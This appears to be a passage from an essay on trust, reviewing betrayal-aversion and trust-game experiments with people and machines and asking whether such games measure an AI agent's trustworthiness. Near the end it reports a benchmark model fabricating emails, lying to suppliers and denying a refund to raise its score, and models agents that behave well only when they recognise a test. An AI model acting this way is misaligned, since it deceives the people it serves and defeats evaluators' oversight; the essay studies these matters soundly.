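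The trustor could take 10 points for herself and 10 for the trustee, or trust. A trusted trustee chose between 15 points each and a split that gave him 22 and her 8. The experimenters asked the trustor what share of trustees would have to choose the equal split before she would trust. They worked out the true share from the trustees' choices. If it was at least as large as her answer, she trusted, and her partner's choice determined what she got. Since she could not influence the true share, she had no reason to misstate her minimum. Other participants answered the same question about a lottery that paid both players the same amounts as the trustee's two options.

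Anyone who cared only about average winnings would accept a chance of 2/7, or 29 per cent. On average, people required a chance of about 40 per cent when a lottery decided the outcome and 55 per cent when a person did. Bohnet and colleagues attribute the gap of 15 percentage points to betrayal aversion, a reluctance to take a risk that depends on another person's choice when one would accept the same risk from chance. The gap was 25 points in Oman and 22 in the United States, but only 8 in Brazil and 9 in China, where it was not statistically significant. The experimenters also ran a lottery with no second player to check that people were not simply reacting to the other player's winnings, and the answers hardly changed.

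Bohnet and colleagues give a formula for the loss that betrayal adds to a bad outcome. Let the good outcome be worth 1, the bad outcome from a lottery 0, and the bad outcome from a betrayal -*b*. Someone who requires a probability *s* of the good outcome from the lottery requires (*s* + *b*)/(1 + *b*) from a person. The average answers of 0.40 for the lottery and 0.55 for a person give *b* = 1/3, so betrayal adds a loss one third as large as the drop from the good outcome to the bad one. Another possible explanation is that people feel they have less control over a stranger than over a lottery, though Bohnet and colleagues think the difference in perceived control could run in either direction.

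In *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (2011), Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser asked whether people dislike betrayal itself or finding out about it. In their game, each player gets $5 if the trustor refuses to trust. If she trusts, the trustee can split $30 equally or keep $28 and leave her $2. In the ordinary version, 65 per cent of trustors trusted. In another version, the experimenters paid each trustor according to a random draw from all the trustees' decisions, so she never learned what her own partner had done. Her chances of an equal split were the same, but 92 per cent trusted.

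The trustees in these games did not know that the experimenters had shielded some trustors. When Aimone and Houser told everyone about the random draw, the share of trustees who took the $28 rose from 66 to 85 per cent. The average return from trusting fell from $6.38 to $3.91, less than the safe $5, and only 59 per cent of trustors trusted. Betrayal aversion therefore stops some people from trusting but also protects those who do, because some trustees avoid betraying a partner who would feel it. Li and Cox, in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, also found that more trustees defected when the trustor could not tell.

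### A felt duty to trust

The psychologist David Dunning and his collaborators found that people often trust more than their forecasts warrant, although betrayal aversion suggests they should trust less. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reviews experiments in which a participant could keep $5 or give it to an anonymous partner, for whom it grew to $20. The partner then returned $10 or kept everything. Participants also estimated the chance that their partner would return the money, and named the lowest chance of winning at which they would bet $5 on a lottery that paid $10.

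| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate that the partner would return money | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance required from a lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Participants who should have trusted, given their own two answers | 30% | 30% |
| Participants who did trust | 64% | 56% |
| Partners who chose to return money | 79% | 90% |

About twice as many people trusted as their own answers justified. Trusting was a good bet, returning $7.90 on average even in Study 1, but the participants did not know that.

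Dunning and colleagues think that people feel obliged to treat a stranger as honest, because keeping the money would imply doubt about the stranger's character. To test this, they had some partners decide by flipping a coin. The change slightly improved the participants' chances, yet the share who gave up their money fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Participants also thought it less rude to keep the $5 when a coin would decide.

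Other explanations did less well. People trusted just as often when their decision was completely private, so they were not trying to gain a good reputation. They were also no more willing to bet on a coin flip when a win would benefit somebody else too. The best predictor of trust was how tense or guilty people expected to feel about withholding the money. It accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in trust, compared with 9 per cent for the expected chance of a return. Of those who trusted, 41 per cent did not want to or were ambivalent, but only 18 per cent had similar doubts about whether they should.

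These results seem to contradict those of Bohnet and colleagues, whose participants preferred taking a risk on a lottery to taking one on a person. The methods may explain part of the difference. Bohnet's participants stated what share of trustees would have to be honest before they would trust one, so they could be demanding without rudely turning down anyone in particular. In Dunning's experiments, participants who kept the $5 were refusing to trust a specific stranger.

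People may also feel both a duty to trust and a fear of betrayal. In Aimone and Houser's experiment, a random draw kept people from learning whether their partner had betrayed them, but the partner still decided his own payment, and trust rose. Trust fell when Dunning's coin replaced the partner's choice, which made betrayal impossible. Both results make sense if the duty was stronger than the fear. Dunning and colleagues doubt that the fear matters much, because people who expected to feel more betrayed were no less likely to trust. But if nearly everyone expects to feel betrayed to a similar degree, the fear could make them all less likely to trust without showing up in such a comparison.

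Hardin could say that participants who expected their partners to keep the money did not trust them, but took a risk out of politeness. This defends his definition, but he would have to admit that the amount people hand over is a poor measure of trust as he understood it. These participants are also difficult for Faulkner to explain, because he thinks trusting people presume that the other person will do the right thing, whereas they felt that they ought to act as if they presumed it.

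The sums were small, and people may be less willing to trust a stranger out of politeness when their savings are at stake. When the experimenters asked participants why they had given the money away, the most common answer was that it was only $5. But some of them had just refused to bet the same $5 on a lottery, and these participants could not explain the difference when the experimenters pointed it out.

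### When trustors impose control

Dunning's participants did not want to insult a stranger by distrusting him. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied what happens when someone does show distrust. In their experiment, published in 2006, one player acted as a worker and decided how much to give up to benefit another, who acted as an employer. The employer could first rule out the lowest amounts. A selfish worker gives as little as he can, so a minimum should only help the employer. But many workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum than when he did not.

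Later researchers have called this reaction "control aversion". *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, which reports experiments on work contracts, suggests a reason for it. A contract that relies on trust and one that relies on incentives send conflicting signals, and people may react to the signal as well as to the money.

Simple models of monitoring leave out the possibility that workers resent it. In James's model, a worker who shirks suffers a loss from breaking his promise, and if his employer monitors him, he also risks losing his wage. Monitoring therefore always makes him more likely to do the work. Suppose shirking saves him effort worth 6, but breaking his promise means a loss of 8. He works without supervision. If his employer introduces checks with a 30 per cent chance of catching him and depriving him of a wage of 10, his expected loss from shirking should rise by 3,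 to 11, giving him even more reason to work. But if he resents the checks and his loss from breaking his promise falls to 2, his expected loss from shirking is only 5. This is less than the 6 he saves, so he shirks.

### Putting feelings into the payoffs

Game theorists can accept these results without giving up game theory, because they can add guilt, fairness or the pain of betrayal to the monetary payoffs and solve the game again.

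In the wholesaler's game, the payoffs to the wholesaler and the trader were (0, 0) for no trust, (5, 10) for honesty and (-10, 15) for theft. Guilt that lowered the trader's payoff from theft by 6 was enough to keep her honest. Any reduction greater than 5 would do the same, because theft gives her only 5 more than honesty.

Theories of fairness predict the same behaviour for another reason. Suppose the trader dislikes being better off than the wholesaler and loses *f* for each unit of difference. She is 25 ahead of him if she steals and 5 ahead if she is honest. Stealing is worth 15 - 25*f* to her and honesty 10 - 5*f*, so she is honest if *f* is above 1/4. This assumes that the two began equally well off. If the wholesaler was much richer, theft might bring them closer together.

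Guilt may also depend on how far she lets him down. A wholesaler who thinks she will be honest with probability *p* expects 15*p* - 10 from trusting her. If she robs him, he gets -10, which is 15*p* less than he expected. If her guilt is half of that shortfall, it is above 5 only when *p* is above 2/3. By Coleman's rule, 2/3 is also the lowest *p* at which he would trust her. When he hands over the stock, she can infer that he expects enough of her for guilt to stop her from stealing it.

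The wholesaler's payoffs can also change. If distress at being robbed by a person lowers his payoff by an extra 5, he needs *p* to be above 75 per cent instead of 67. If he has no fear of betrayal, but the embarrassment of refusing her would lower his payoff by 4, he should trust her whenever *p* is above 40 per cent, which makes Dunning's participants look much less irrational.

So many repairs are possible that it is hard to tell which is right. In *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2024) consider trustees who feel guilt and trustees who want to reciprocate kindness. Trustees who feel guilt return more to a trustor who expected a lot, while those who reciprocate kindness return more to one who expected little, because his trust was more generous. In the published version, Attanasi and colleagues add that anonymous players cannot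 know each other's feelings, so a theorist cannot assume, as the simplest solutions do, that the trustor knows how much guilt would bother the trustee. They used a questionnaire to find out what trustees cared about.

Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, designed a trust game in which guilt and a dislike of inequality make opposite predictions. When the players started with more unequal sums, the share of trustors who trusted fell from 34 to 14 per cent, and the share of trustees who shared fell from 44 to 20 per cent. Stringhi concludes that dislike of inequality was the main motive. But trustees also thought that trustors expected less of them in the unequal game, so guilt that depends on expectations could also explain some of the fall in sharing.

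### Kuipers's defence of game theory

In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers makes a more general case for such repairs. He argues that when game theory recommends a disastrous choice, the fault usually lies in an oversimplified measure of utility, not in the theory. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each get one year in jail if both stay silent and three if both testify. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other gets four years. Self-interested prisoners therefore both testify and get three years each.

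Kuipers thinks the model leaves out trustworthiness. He adds 1 to each prisoner's payoff for staying silent and subtracts 1 for testifying. If the other prisoner stays silent, silence is now worth 0 and testifying -1. If the other testifies, silence is worth -3 and testifying -4. Both prisoners therefore stay silent. Some critics object that this is no longer the prisoner's dilemma, and Kuipers replies that this is his point. Others want payoffs to contain only objective quantities such as money or jail time. He answers that even a good poker player has to judge an opponent's character, so a player who considered only the cards would play badly.

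Whether the repair works depends on the payoffs, as Kuipers admits in a shorter article for *Communications of the ACM*. In that article's game, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Adding 1 for cooperating and subtracting 1 for defecting makes the two choices equally good against a cooperator, at 4 each. In the wholesaler's game, the same adjustment would give the trader 11 for honesty and 14 for theft, so she would still steal. The adjustment would have to be more than 2.5 in each direction to make honesty the better choice.

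Kuipers also says that if a model recommends a choice that is obviously worse than the alternatives, the model is probably wrong. This is sensible advice for designing an AI system, because a designer can decide what the system should value, and Kuipers worries that systems built on crude utilities will exploit people who cooperate with them. It is less reliable as a claim about people, who do overfish lakes and betray their accomplices. A model that makes cooperation the best choice for everyone would fail to predict this behavior.

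Dunning and colleagues tested this directly by giving students a trust game and a game presented like a prisoner's dilemma, which had the same payoffs as the trust game but had both players choose at the same time. In two studies, 63 and 56 per cent trusted in the trust game, while only 31 and 36 per cent cooperated in the other. A fixed bonus for cooperation cannot explain both results. The students expected slightly less of their partners in the second game, but this explained only part of the difference.

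### What the repaired payoffs explain

A theorist could say that the students valued cooperation more in the trust game because it reminded them of doing someone a favour, while the other game reminded them of gambling. Dunning and colleagues found that people do see the two games this way. But if the theorist infers this extra value from the students' choices and then uses it to explain those same choices, she explains very little, because she could have done the same if the results had been reversed.

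The remedy is to fix the payoffs in one situation and use them to predict behaviour in another. Suppose the trader is honest when theft would bring her 5 more than honesty, but steals when it would bring her 8 more. Her guilt must be worth between 5 and 8. A theorist who believes that guilt is a fixed amount must predict that she will be honest when theft would bring her 3 more and steal when it would bring her 12 more. James cites experiments by Chris Snijders and Gideon Keren in which people were indeed less likely to honour trust when they had more to gain from exploiting it.

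Some revised models have passed harder tests. Aimone and Houser predicted that trustees would betray more often if their partners could not find out, and the trustees did. Because the money was the same in both cases, this result favours models in which guilt depends on what the trustor will feel over models in which guilt is fixed. Falk and Kosfeld's experiment also counts against treating conscience as a constant, because the employer's behaviour changed how much the workers were willing to give. Theorists can add a term for this too, but each new term gives them another number to adjust, and they need more experiments to show that they did not choose the number to fit the existing results.

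Even if a repaired model predicted every choice correctly, it would not explain why betrayal is wrong. As with the company behind Ines's chatbot, the payoffs measure how strongly someone responds to an obligation, not whether she has one. Guilt doesn't show that she has one either, because people can feel guilty about things they were right to do. A mafioso would be right to tell the police about a planned murder, but he may feel terrible about betraying his friends. If his guilt is strong enough, the model will correctly predict that he keeps quiet.

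Even if game theorists only want to predict conduct, the experiments suggest that people consider what they morally ought to do when deciding whether to trust. Dunning's participants often said that they ought to trust a stranger even though they did not want to. A single payoff for trusting combines what they wanted to do with what they thought they ought to do, so it can represent how inclined they were to hand over the $5 but not the conflict they described.

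## Do people treat machines as partners or as gambles?

Many of Dunning's participants felt that they ought to trust a stranger, and fewer handed over their money when a coin decided what the stranger did than when the stranger chose. People might respond to a machine as they would to the stranger or to the coin. If their trust in it is only a forecast, they should treat it like a lottery with the same odds. If they treat it as a partner, they should also fear betrayal and may feel rude when they refuse to trust it.

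These two feelings have opposite effects on trust, which makes the experiments hard to interpret. A wholesaler who regards a machine as a gamble needs a 67 per cent chance that it will return his money. Suppose that theft by a person would distress him by an extra 5, and that refusing a person would embarrass him by 4. He then needs only a 55 per cent chance from a human trader. If the trader and the machine each have a 60 per cent chance of returning the money, he trusts the trader but not the machine. If refusing the trader would embarrass him by only 1, he needs a 70 per cent chance from her, so when both have a 68 per cent chance he trusts only the machine. People may therefore trust machines less than humans because they feel no need to be polite to machines, rather than because they fear betrayal by them.

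### Calibrated reliance

Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments conducted mainly since 2020 and concludes that people rely on algorithms in some settings and not in others, with no general aversion or preference. Irlenbusch therefore asks whether their reliance is calibrated, that is, whether it matches what the system can do and the safeguards around it. Someone who treats a machine as a gamble and judges the odds correctly is well calibrated, but Irlenbusch allows that people may also resist AI on principle.

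Some experiments in the survey suggest that people think like gamblers. Germann and Merkle found that investors cared more about returns than about whether a human or an algorithm produced them, although they struggled to tell skill from luck. But Bauer and Gill found that when a human decision-maker overrode an algorithm's score, the person affected saw the override as a real act of kindness. People may judge an algorithm by its results and still look for good intentions in the human who uses it.

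The survey also reports that people underuse both human and AI agents, even those that demonstrably outperform them, because they want to keep control. An experimenter who compares a machine only with the participant's own judgement could mistake this for distrust of machines. To test for distrust of machines, the experiment needs to compare a machine with another person.

### The same odds from a person and a machine

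*Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo et al., 2025) compared betrayal aversion towards human and algorithmic advisers in an experimental financial market. Participants could delegate to an expert adviser of either kind, and the risk of betrayal was the same for both. Betrayal aversion made participants significantly less willing to delegate to the human, which reduced their subsequent earnings by 20 per cent. They showed no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm.

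The participants therefore behaved like forecasters only towards the algorithm. By Irlenbusch's standard, they relied too little on the human adviser. But a participant who would have found betrayal very painful may have been right to give up some money to avoid it.

In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) used a trust game in which the trustee was either a human or a machine that made each choice with the same probability as human trustees. They also measured participants' dislike of risks with unknown odds and their beliefs about how others would behave. Neither the dislike nor the beliefs changed when the machine replaced the human. Even after accounting for both, participants trusted humans less than the machine.

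Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger towards human trustees while participants were still deciding. Participants seem to have resented the possibility of betrayal, although an angry expression does not show what someone is angry about.

This is good evidence that people fear betrayal by other people, but it is less informative about AI. A machine that only matches the probabilities of human choices is a lottery. It does not decide whether to keep the money, so participants had little reason to treat it as a partner. People might react differently to an AI agent that considers the trustor's situation before it acts.

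### When ChatGPT decides for another player

For *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,552 people online. Of these, 2,905 played five games for money, and the rest tried to identify which decisions came from AI. In some cases, a January 2023 version of ChatGPT made the decision for one of the players. That player still received the resulting payoff, so the decision affected a real person's earnings even when ChatGPT made it.

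In the trust game, trustors could send 2 units, which the experimenters tripled, and trustees could return up to 6. The table also includes an ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of 10 units and both get nothing if the second player refuses.

| Participants' decisions | When the other player decided | When ChatGPT decided for the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Trustors who sent money | 74% | 62% |
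| Average amount that trustees returned | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Players who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Players who cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Trustors were right to be more careful with ChatGPT in the trust game, where it showed little trustworthiness. But it always cooperated in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating had the higher expected payoff whenever the other player was more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. The 30 per cent who did not cooperate with ChatGPT got 5 units when they could have had 8. They received no feedback between games, so they could not discover their mistake.

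Trustees returned 0.2 units less when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them, even though a human would receive whatever they sent back. A poor forecast can't explain this, because trustees moved last and had nothing left to predict. On Karen Jones's account, trustworthy people respond to the fact that someone is counting on them. These trustees may have felt that a player whose decision came from ChatGPT was not really counting on them.

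*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) supports this explanation. In its modified trust game, borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the lending decision, even though the monetary incentives were the same. The effect was larger for delegation to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers explained that the lender had put in little effort and had hardly been involved. Lenders were still more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person.

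Dvorak and colleagues also had some participants play without knowing whether the other player had delegated the decision to ChatGPT. These participants expected others to delegate often, and players did so in about 41 per cent of decisions. If participants were only forecasting what the other player would do, their behaviour should have fallen between the two columns of the table. Instead, they acted much as they did towards humans. They seem to have given an unknown partner the benefit of the doubt, and withdrawn it only when they knew that a machine was deciding.

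### Trust over repeated rounds

Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six trustees, some labelled as human and others as AI. A program controlled every trustee, and each had a fixed 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of returning money. Participants had to learn these rates from experience.

Participants invested equally in humans and AI at the start. Over time, they invested more often in AI, mainly because they were less likely to stop investing after a loss with AI than after a loss with a human. They reacted to successful investments in the same way whether the trustee was human or AI.

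Tan and colleagues analysed these choices with a learning model in which each result moves a person's expectation part of the way towards that result. The learning rate is the fraction of the distance it moves. Suppose a participant expects a 50 per cent chance of a return and then loses twice. With a learning rate of 0.3, her estimate falls to 35 per cent and then to about 25. With a rate of 0.1, it falls to 45 and then to about 41, so she will probably keep investing. Participants had lower learning rates after losses when playing with AI.

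This could mean that they treated AI as a gamble. A loss on a slot machine is bad luck, but a loss to a person seems to reveal her character. Each trustee's odds of returning money were fixed, whether it was labelled human or AI, so a loss was equally informative about either, and participants should have learned equally from both. Instead, their investments in humans fell faster when the humans returned money less often, while their investments in AI followed much the same course whatever its return rate. Trust in AI may be more resilient, as Tan and colleagues say, but here it was poorly calibrated.

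The model also suggests that participants chose more randomly when they played with AI. Random choices alone would raise investment in a trustee that usually keeps the money, so some of the extra investment may not reflect trust.

### Why the results conflict

Participants trusted the machine more than people in Delle Foglie and colleagues' experiment and less in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment. The most important difference is that Delle Foglie's machine drew its decisions at random from human odds, while Dvorak's made its own choices. Delle Foglie's participants expected the machine to behave like people, so only their feelings about the trustee could explain the difference in trust. Dvorak's participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, at 2.08 versus 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their forecasts for AI and humans differed as well as their feelings, though the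 0.17 gap in ratings may not explain the whole 12-point fall in trust.

Who receives the money could also matter. Cox's experiments showed that trustors send some of their money out of generosity, and they have no reason to be generous to a machine whose winnings go to no one. Experiments with such a machine should therefore find less trust. This can't explain Dvorak and colleagues' result, however, because a person received the money in every case.

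Tan and colleagues found an advantage for AI because their participants played repeatedly; a single round would have missed it. Unlike Dvorak and colleagues, they found no difference in the first rounds, but a modest difference could go undetected in a group of 148 people. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that repeated play might correct people's misconceptions about AI, but in Tan and colleagues' experiment it made people too patient with AI trustees that rarely returned anything.

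The remaining conflict is that Dunning's participants trusted less when a coin replaced the partner's decision, while Delle Foglie's trusted more when a random machine replaced the partner. Neither the odds nor repetition explains this difference. Courtesy may have been the stronger feeling in Dunning's experiments and fear of betrayal in Delle Foglie's, but nobody has measured both in the same people with a machine as the trustee.

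### Machines that seem to choose

The management scholars Bart Vanneste and Phanish Puranam offer a theory of when people will fear betrayal by a machine. Their theory, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, is based on perceived agency, or how far a machine seems to think, plan and act for itself. People's trust depends mostly on the designer when they see little agency in a machine, and mostly on the machine itself when they see a lot. A machine with a name and a voice may seem more capable and benevolent, which increases trust, but people also expect its failures to feel more like betrayal, which reduces trust.

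Bohnet and colleagues' participants required, on average, a 40 per cent chance of a good outcome from a lottery and 55 per cent from a person. Suppose a user with the same requirements treats a plain shopping assistant as a lottery. She thinks it has a 45 per cent chance of spending her money well, so she uses it. The developer then gives it a name and a friendly voice, so that a failure would bring half the extra pain of betrayal by a person. She now requires about 49 per cent. If the new design raises her estimate to 52 per cent, she keeps using the assistant, but if it raises it only to 47, she stops, although she thinks better of the assistant than before.

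*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested humanlike design on 2,400 people in six countries. Participants knew they were chatting with an AI model, GPT-4o. Some versions had a human name, an informal style and varying response times, some were warmer and more empathetic, and some combined all these features. On a five-point scale, participants rated the combined version 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest one. But neither a questionnaire nor a trust game with real money showed a general rise in trust. Design choices that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another.

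Vanneste and Puranam's theory allows for this, since the gain in apparent benevolence could outweigh the fear of betrayal in some places but not in others. But this is not a strong test of the theory, because the humanlike versions did not make the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. They may have changed its manner without making it seem much more of an agent.

### Another way to read the payoffs

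In *Committing to interdependence*, Razin and Feigh (2021) think one model can explain trust in both people and machines. They use interdependence theory, which psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed in the 1950s. The theory divides a person's payoffs according to who controls them.

In one of Razin and Feigh's examples, a driver decides whether to let a self-driving car take over. If she trusts the car, she gets 50 if it works and -100 if it fails. If she drives herself, she gets -50 if she has an accident that the car would have avoided, and 30 if she learns that the car would have failed. The theory compares averages:

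- Her own choice: trusting the car averages -25 and driving averages -10, a difference of 15 in favour of driving.
- The car's reliability: she averages 0 if it works and -35 if it doesn't, a difference of 35.
- The match between the two: she averages 40 if she trusts a working car or refuses a faulty one, and -75 if she gets it wrong, a difference of 115.

The match matters most to her, so she needs calibrated reliance in Irlenbusch's sense. But these averages treat the car as equally likely to work or fail, so they measure what is at stake for her, not how reliable the car is.

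Razin and Feigh gave 60 people eight of 34 scenarios each. Half the scenarios involved another person, such as a stranger watching the participant's luggage, and half involved a machine, such as a robot giving directions during a fire. Each scenario came with a table of payoffs for both parties. Backward induction accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in whether people trusted. Statistical models that used the interdependence measures fitted the choices better, and one fitted them perfectly.

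The perfect fit is less impressive than it sounds, because that model matched each decision to the most similar ones in its data and could largely memorise them. All the models did worse on new decisions, but the interdependence measures still beat chance, while most of the game-theoretic strategies barely did. The most useful measure was how much the trustor gained from matching trust to trustworthiness, followed by how much the trustee gained from being trustworthy.

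The results were very similar for people and machines. Most participants said they had paid more attention to the payoff table than to the story, so the experiment gave them little reason to care who or what the trustee was. The similarity therefore doesn't show that they treated both as gambles. The success of interdependence theory doesn't show that they saw the machines as partners either, because the theory is another way of summarising payoffs. Razin and Feigh acknowledge that if Dunning is right that people trust strangers out of respect, trust in robots may need a separate theory.

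### Feeling betrayed and being wronged

How people feel about machines does not settle whether machines can betray them. Someone may feel betrayed when nobody has wronged him, or feel nothing because he hasn't noticed the wrong. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment on romance scams, 22 people spent seven days in contact with two partners, a human and a language model, who followed the same scam instructions. Participants trusted the language model considerably more. A few briefly doubted that it was human, and 20 of the 22 identified it after the experimenters revealed that one partner was an AI. Since both partners were deceiving them, the stronger trust was not a sign of greater trustworthiness.

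The opposite mistake is possible with an algorithmic financial adviser. Suppose an investor, like the participants in Kormylo and colleagues' market, has no fear of betrayal by the algorithm, but the firm that owns it has set it to recommend the funds that pay the firm the highest commission. The firm has betrayed her, whatever she feels about the software. If Vanneste and Puranam are right, a more humanlike adviser would make her think less about the firm. She might also blame the firm too little once she found out, since Irlenbusch reports an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people punished delegators less severely when a machine failed at the task than when a human did. Whether the algorithm has also betrayed her depends on whether it can owe her anything, and her feelings are not evidence either way.

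## Can trust games measure whether an AI agent is trustworthy?

People's feelings about a machine are poor evidence of how it will treat them, so it makes sense to look at what the machine does. Trust games seem to offer an easy way to do this. An experimenter can make a language model the trustee, tell it that a stranger has sent it money, and measure how much it gives back. But many researchers have instead made the model the trustor or asked it to predict what other players will do.

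### Language models in investment games

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard each play a trust game against itself between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points, and the trustee received three times what the trustor sent. In a single round, all three models sent about half their points, as people had in an earlier experiment. As trustees, the models returned between 23 and 32 per cent of everything they held, compared with 17 per cent for people. A trustor who had sent all 12 points needed the trustee to return 25 per cent to break even.

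This generosity was unstable. In the first round of a six-round game, ChatGPT-4 returned 51 per cent and people returned 34 per cent, but Bard and Claude returned only about 20 per cent. Human trustors sent more after a generous return, whereas the models mostly didn't react. Personas had the largest effect, at least twice that of changing the model. In the one-round game, Claude returned nothing when told to play a selfish person, and all three models returned between 37 and 50 per cent when told to be unselfish. A customer might therefore learn more about an agent from its instructions than from which model it runs on.

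*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* describes a way to measure how much a model expects trustees to return. The model sees what five trustees returned and predicts what share another trustee would return. The researchers use that prediction to generate five new returns, show them to the model and ask again. After about 20 repetitions, the starting figures no longer affect the predictions, which then reflect what the model expected before it saw any evidence. Human trustees return 37 per cent of the tripled money on average. Of the 20 models in the study, GPT-4.1 had expectations closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected trustees to return less.

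A model with low expectations of others is not necessarily dishonest itself. When the researchers made GPT-4.1 the trustee, the amounts it returned had a correlation of 0.82 with the amounts its expectations implied. But a calculation that started with no expectations did nearly as well, at 0.79. GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on who had sent the money: about 35 per cent would be returned to a warm but incompetent trustor, and about 20 per cent to a competent but cold one.

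*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) studied models as trustors. Each model played ten rounds with $10 per round, against a program that always returned nothing, half or all of the tripled money. The table shows what two of the models earned as a share of the maximum possible.

| Model and instruction | Program returns nothing | Program returns half | Program returns everything |
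|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, maximise profit | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| o3-mini, seek risk | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seek risk | 57% | 99% | 98% |

OpenAI's o3-mini sent little or nothing when told to maximise profit, even to a trustee that returned everything, and sent everything when told to seek risk, even to a trustee that returned nothing. DeepSeek-R1 experimented in the early rounds and then adjusted to what the trustee returned. These results show how the models invest, but they don't show how either would treat someone who trusted it.

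### Comparing different measures

If trust games measured a stable trait, other measures of that trait should give similar results. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested this for trust between two copies of the same model, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. They first tried to build trust, for example with a few friendly exchanges or an instruction describing a long collaboration. They then measured one copy's trust in the other by giving it a psychological questionnaire about the other copy, offering it imaginary investments of up to $100,000, or having the other copy try to change its mind on a contentious question.

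The methods that raised one score often did little for the others or lowered them. Combining friendly conversation with instructions to the trustor was the most effective way to make a model change its mind but the least effective way to make it invest. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the high questionnaire scores partly reflect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Their results concern trust, but they also give reason to doubt that a single game can measure trustworthiness, since a model that is careful with its imaginary money may still let a friendly stranger talk it into something harmful.

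Asking a model what it would do is no more reliable. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models how traits such as age or education affect people's willingness to trust, then had the models play trustors with those traits. A rank correlation of 1 between predictions and play would mean that the groups came out in the predicted order, and -1 would mean the reverse order. The correlation was typically between 0.4 and 0.5 when the models knew the rules of the game before they predicted. The larger Llama model did worst on age when it did not know the rules, with a correlation of -1.

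Mannekote and colleagues also had the models forecast their own moves in a game of up to six rounds, against a trustee that returned a fixed sum. The forecasts generally got worse the further ahead the models looked. The models were small, and Mannekote and colleagues think models trained to reason at length might be more consistent. But an agent's assurance that it will be honest next month is weak evidence if nobody has compared its earlier assurances with its conduct.

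### What a game score establishes

Language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about trust games, so a model playing one may be repeating what it has read. OpenAI's o1-mini seems to have done this in Li and colleagues' experiment. When told to maximise profit, it sent nothing and explained that a trustee in a one-shot game would keep everything. That is the textbook answer for a one-shot game, but this game had ten rounds, and the researchers had told the model how many were left. A model that returns money generously could equally be repeating what the literature reports about human subjects.

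The model also gives up nothing when it produces the number 15. A student's return of $15 is informative because it leaves the student with $15 less to spend. D'Cruz's complaint that the trustee's motive is indeterminate is even stronger for the model, because it is unclear whether the model was tempted to keep the money.

A defender of the games could answer that an agent booking a traveller's hotel has no money of its own at stake either, so the game is closer to the agent's work than to the experiment with students. That is fair, but the score's usefulness then depends on whether agents that return more in the game are also more honest at work. There is little evidence that they are. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors* measured how closely 20 models' expectations matched people's and compared this with the models' results on other tests. The closeness of the match was unrelated to how well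 the models followed instructions, and the models that best matched people tended to give riskier answers on a safety test.

Models may face something closer to temptation when a score depends on what they do, since developers often train them to achieve high scores. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model manages a simulated vending-machine business and is ranked by its final bank balance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third. According to a Russian news report, *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), it fabricated confirmation emails, lied to suppliers, and decided to ignore a customer's request for a refund on a defective item because paying would reduce its balance and its score. Although the customer was imaginary, the test reveals more than an investment game because honesty lowered the score.

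### Fifty clean trials

Even a realistic test has a limit, as a short calculation shows. Suppose an evaluator thinks an agent is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy agent would pass every trial, while an untrustworthy one would have a 95 per cent chance of passing each one. The agent then passes 50 trials in a row.

An untrustworthy agent would manage this with a probability of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7 per cent. Out of 1,000 agents, half of them trustworthy, all 500 trustworthy ones and about 38 of the others would have clean records. The chance that an agent with a clean record is trustworthy is therefore 500/538, or about 93 per cent.

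But if the untrustworthy agents recognise every test and behave well, all 1,000 agents have clean records. The chance stays at 50 per cent, and more trials would not change it. The table also gives results for agents that recognise only some of the tests and pass 95 per cent of the rest.

| Share of tests that untrustworthy agents recognise | Chance that an agent with 50 clean trials is trustworthy |
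|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Half | 78% |
| Four fifths | 63% |
| All | 50% |

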